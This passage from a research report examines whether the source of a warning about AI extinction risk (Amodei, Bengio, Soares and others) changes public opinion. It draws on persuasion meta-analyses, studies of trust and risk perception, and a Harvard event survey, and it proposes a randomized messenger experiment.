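Even 0.35 may be too high for the AI debate. Kumkale and colleagues used only experiments in which participants saw the credible source as more credible. Some of these compared sources much further apart in credibility than Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, such as Oppenheimer and *Pravda* in Hovland and Weiss's study.

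### Listeners who already have an opinion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in the 1980s that a speaker's credibility matters most to people who have little motive or ability to weigh the argument. A retired engineer with a free evening may check Geoffrey Hinton's reasoning step by step, while a parent half-listening to the car radio is more likely to notice only that a Nobel laureate sounds worried.

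Kumkale and colleagues found that this was true only of people who did not yet have an opinion on the topic. The table shows the credible source's advantage (d) right after the message and about two weeks later.

| Listeners | Right after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion yet, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
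| Existing opinion, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people with an existing opinion, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance. It also didn't matter whether the topic affected their own lives. They seem to have judged the message mostly by what they already thought.

Among people with no opinion, the source also mattered less at first when they received the message more than once. The credible source's advantage fell from 0.78 to 0.27 in about two weeks after a single exposure, but only from 0.53 to 0.37 after repeated exposure, perhaps because people had absorbed more of the argument.

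These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves because nobody randomly assigned opinions to participants. Two coders judged from each topic whether people were likely to have an opinion, and topics differ in other ways too.

The choice of speaker probably mattered more in early 2023, when most people were hearing about extinction from AI for the first time, than it does now. In the Public First poll of September 2026, about 85% of Americans gave some estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity, which suggests that most now have an opinion. But many of those opinions may be weak, since few voters had ranked AI among their top issues that spring. Kumkale and colleagues point out that people who distrust their own opinion may pay more attention to new information.

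### What remains after a few weeks

Hovland and Weiss's trusted sources lost their advantage within four weeks. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, examined whether this happens because trusted speakers lose influence or because distrusted speakers gain it. They combined 72 datasets in which people had a reason to doubt a message, usually a distrusted source but sometimes a note that the message was false.

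Mostly, the trusted speakers lost influence, with agreement with them falling by 0.21 over time. Agreement with the doubtful messages rose by 0.08, but so did agreement among people who received no message.

People who received a doubtful message also agreed with it slightly more than people who received nothing, by 0.19 at first and 0.30 later. Almost none of these messages pushed opinion the other way, although Joe Napolitano's plea for weaker courts did so slightly in the experiment by Walster and colleagues. If warnings about AI work the same way, one from a distrusted executive will usually move listeners slightly towards believing it, rather than convince them that AI is safe.

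A message that people had reason to doubt became clearly more persuasive over time (by 0.25) only when they learned the reason after the message and had been able and motivated to think about what it said. This might happen to someone who watches a careful video about AI risk and learns at the end that an AI safety group paid for it, but it probably won't happen to someone who sees Sam Altman's name in a headline before reading his warning.

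Most of the participants were American university students in a laboratory or classroom, and few real audiences concentrate as hard. Real audiences also hear the speaker's name again. Kumkale and colleagues calculated that in a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland, a credible source started with an advantage of 0.35. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.75 among people the experimenters had reminded of the source, and 0.02 among the rest.

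News stories about Amodei's warnings usually name Anthropic, which reminds readers where the warnings come from. But a person who remembers only that "some scientists think AI could kill us" no longer has a particular person or company to distrust.

### A scientist and a news article

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether the source of a claim about AI affects how people respond to it, though the claims concerned energy use, not extinction. The study randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce the energy used by buildings, and two read that AI might consume as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one text cited a scientific source and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

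Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing rated it 8.5 on average. The table shows how far each text moved that rating.

| Message | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message mattered a great deal, but the source hardly mattered, even though participants had said beforehand that they trusted scientists far more than the news media (about 74 versus 47 out of 100).

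The source clearly affected only one of the attitudes that Brodeur and colleagues measured. People who had read the favourable message were somewhat keener on an AI-enabled fridge when the message came from scientists. With 14 outcomes and two messages, chance alone would produce one or two such differences on average. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of home heating in which the wording made a difference but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

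But this was a weak test of the messenger. The texts differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" and "a recent news article", and named no individual. The news article was also reporting research. Neither source had an obvious stake in the answer, whereas a listener who hears about extinction from the head of an AI company knows that the speaker sells AI. Participants also answered straight away, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of either text lasted.

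### The audience at Harvard

Estimates of the risk rose less at the Harvard book event of March 2026 than the change in the median, from 50% to 70%, suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave people seven ranges to choose from, and the median moved up by one range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 didn't move.

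People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the finding that people without a settled opinion are easier to influence. But there was no comparison audience, so nobody can separate the effect of Nate Soares's credibility from that of his arguments.

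The audience was unusual in that its estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered beforehand did not complete the second survey, so the 89 who completed both may have been more interested than the rest. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an hour's discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and sensed what answer the organisers hoped for, though the moderator's counterarguments may have limited this.

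Soares was also one of the paper's two authors. That's no reason to doubt the counts, but he had an interest in showing that such events change minds.

### Trust as a cause or a consequence

Messenger experiments show that credibility can change opinions, at least briefly. But when a survey finds that trust and opinions go together, people's opinions may be shaping whom they trust. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared two models of how trust and opinions are related, using three datasets on British attitudes to genetically modified food.

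In the "causal chain" model, trust comes first. A shopper who trusts the regulators sees less risk in modified food, so she accepts it. In the "associationist" model, the shopper starts with a general view of modified food. If she dislikes it, she rates its risks as high and its benefits as low, and also says she distrusts the regulators.

The data favoured the associationist model. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found genetically modified food, rather than determining it. A general good or bad feeling, which psychologists call "affect", accounted for much of the connection between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

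People's liking for a technology can create a correlation between trust and perceived risk even if neither influences the other. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that liking for genetically modified food has a correlation of 0.6 with trust in regulators and −0.7 with perceived risk. If liking influences both and nothing else links them, trust and perceived risk will have a correlation of 0.6 × −0.7, or −0.42. A researcher who finds a correlation of −0.45 might conclude that trust makes people feel safe, when liking explains nearly all of the correlation.

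If trust in regulators makes people like modified food, and liking it makes them see less risk, the expected correlation between trust and perceived risk is also −0.42. So surveys taken at one moment can't fully rule out an influence of trust.

Other research on modified food supports the associationist model or a more complicated one. Boecker and Nocella, in *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, found support for the associationist model in surveys of Italian and German consumers. They also argue that trust can't simply come before perceived risk, because people have no need to trust anyone until they think something could go wrong. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) worry that people may form all these judgments at once. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, warns that influence may run in both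 directions. For example, someone who distrusts a seed company may come to fear its soya, and then distrust the company more for selling it.

In the model that Siegrist and colleagues fitted to Zürich students' answers, trust shapes people's views, not the reverse, so researchers haven't settled which way the influence runs. Experiments that vary the source are better evidence that trust has some influence, and the effect they find is modest. If a poll finds a much stronger link between trusting Bengio and fearing AI, part of that link probably comes from people trusting him because they already agree with him.

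### Why people believe leaders they distrust

Many Americans distrust the heads of AI companies and also fear what these leaders warn about. The associationist model offers a simple explanation, which is that people who dislike AI may express that dislike in their answers to both survey questions.

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment offers some support. People who read about AI's electricity use also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by about 10 points on the 200-point scale. A bad impression of one aspect of AI seems to have affected their view of AI as a whole. But participants could also have reasoned that anything that uses so much electricity is bad for humanity, and the experiment did not measure trust in AI leaders.

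There are several other explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People doubt the leaders' conduct but not their honesty | The same respondents say that Altman acts irresponsibly and that he tells the truth about the danger |
| People dislike AI in general | Reading about AI's electricity use increases both fear of extinction and distrust of AI leaders |
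| Fear of AI causes distrust | A professor's warning that mentions no company reduces trust in AI leaders |
| Distrust causes fear of AI | News that an AI executive lied about money increases fear of extinction |
| People remember the warning but not who gave it | Reminding them that AI leaders gave it makes them believe it less |
| People believe the warning because it seems to hurt the speaker | The same reminder makes them believe it more |
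| People learned to fear AI from films, incidents or other speakers | The reminder changes nothing, and people who never heard the leaders' warnings are equally afraid |

The reminder is especially useful because the last three explanations predict different results from it. Pollsters could test it cheaply by asking everyone how likely AI is to cause human extinction, after telling a random half that several heads of AI companies have warned of this. If the two halves gave similar answers, the reminder might still have had an effect, since it may lead some people to believe the warning less and others more. The pollsters should therefore also ask whether respondents think such warnings help or hurt the companies.

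### The same warning from four speakers

None of the AI studies discussed above randomly varied whether the same extinction warning came from a company head, a former employee, an academic or a campaigner. Zhang's Chinese experiment came closest. Its six sources included scientists and AI companies, but no former employee or campaigner.

Researchers could ask Amodei, Jacob Coxon, Bengio and Soares to agree on a warning of about 150 words that all four would sign, so that nobody would have to deceive participants about who said what. Four groups would each read the warning under a different signer's name, with a line about that person's job. A fifth group would read it with no name, and a sixth would read something unrelated. Comparing the fifth group with the sixth would show the effect of the warning alone, and comparing each named group with the fifth would show the effect of attributing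 it to that person.

People already have opinions about famous figures, so a second version could use only descriptions, such as "the head of a leading AI company". If Amodei did better than the description, his own reputation would be helping him.

The experiment would need to be large. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that 394 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group. A difference of 0.1 is a sensible target, since these four speakers differ less than Oppenheimer and *Pravda* and the effect will probably fade. If a quarter of participants didn't return for a later survey, researchers would need to start with about 2,100 per group, or 12,600 in all.

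At least a week before reading anything, participants should say how likely they think extinction from AI is, how sure they are and how much they know about the subject. After reading, they should answer the first question again, rate the speaker's honesty and knowledge separately, and have a chance to sign a real petition. *Factors Associated With Information Credibility Perceptions* (Ou and Ho, 2024) combined 85 studies of what makes information seem credible, but a person can find a warning credible and still not change their mind, so asking only about credibility would not be enough.

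All participants should also say how much they trust the heads of AI companies. If people who read Bengio's warning trusted them less than people who read the unrelated text, that would be evidence that fear of AI causes distrust.

Four to six weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions, after reminding a random half of each named group who the warning's signer was. If the signer's identity still affected answers only among people who got the reminder, that would suggest that a distrusted executive's warning can keep influencing people after their distrust of him has stopped weakening it, at least until his name comes up again.
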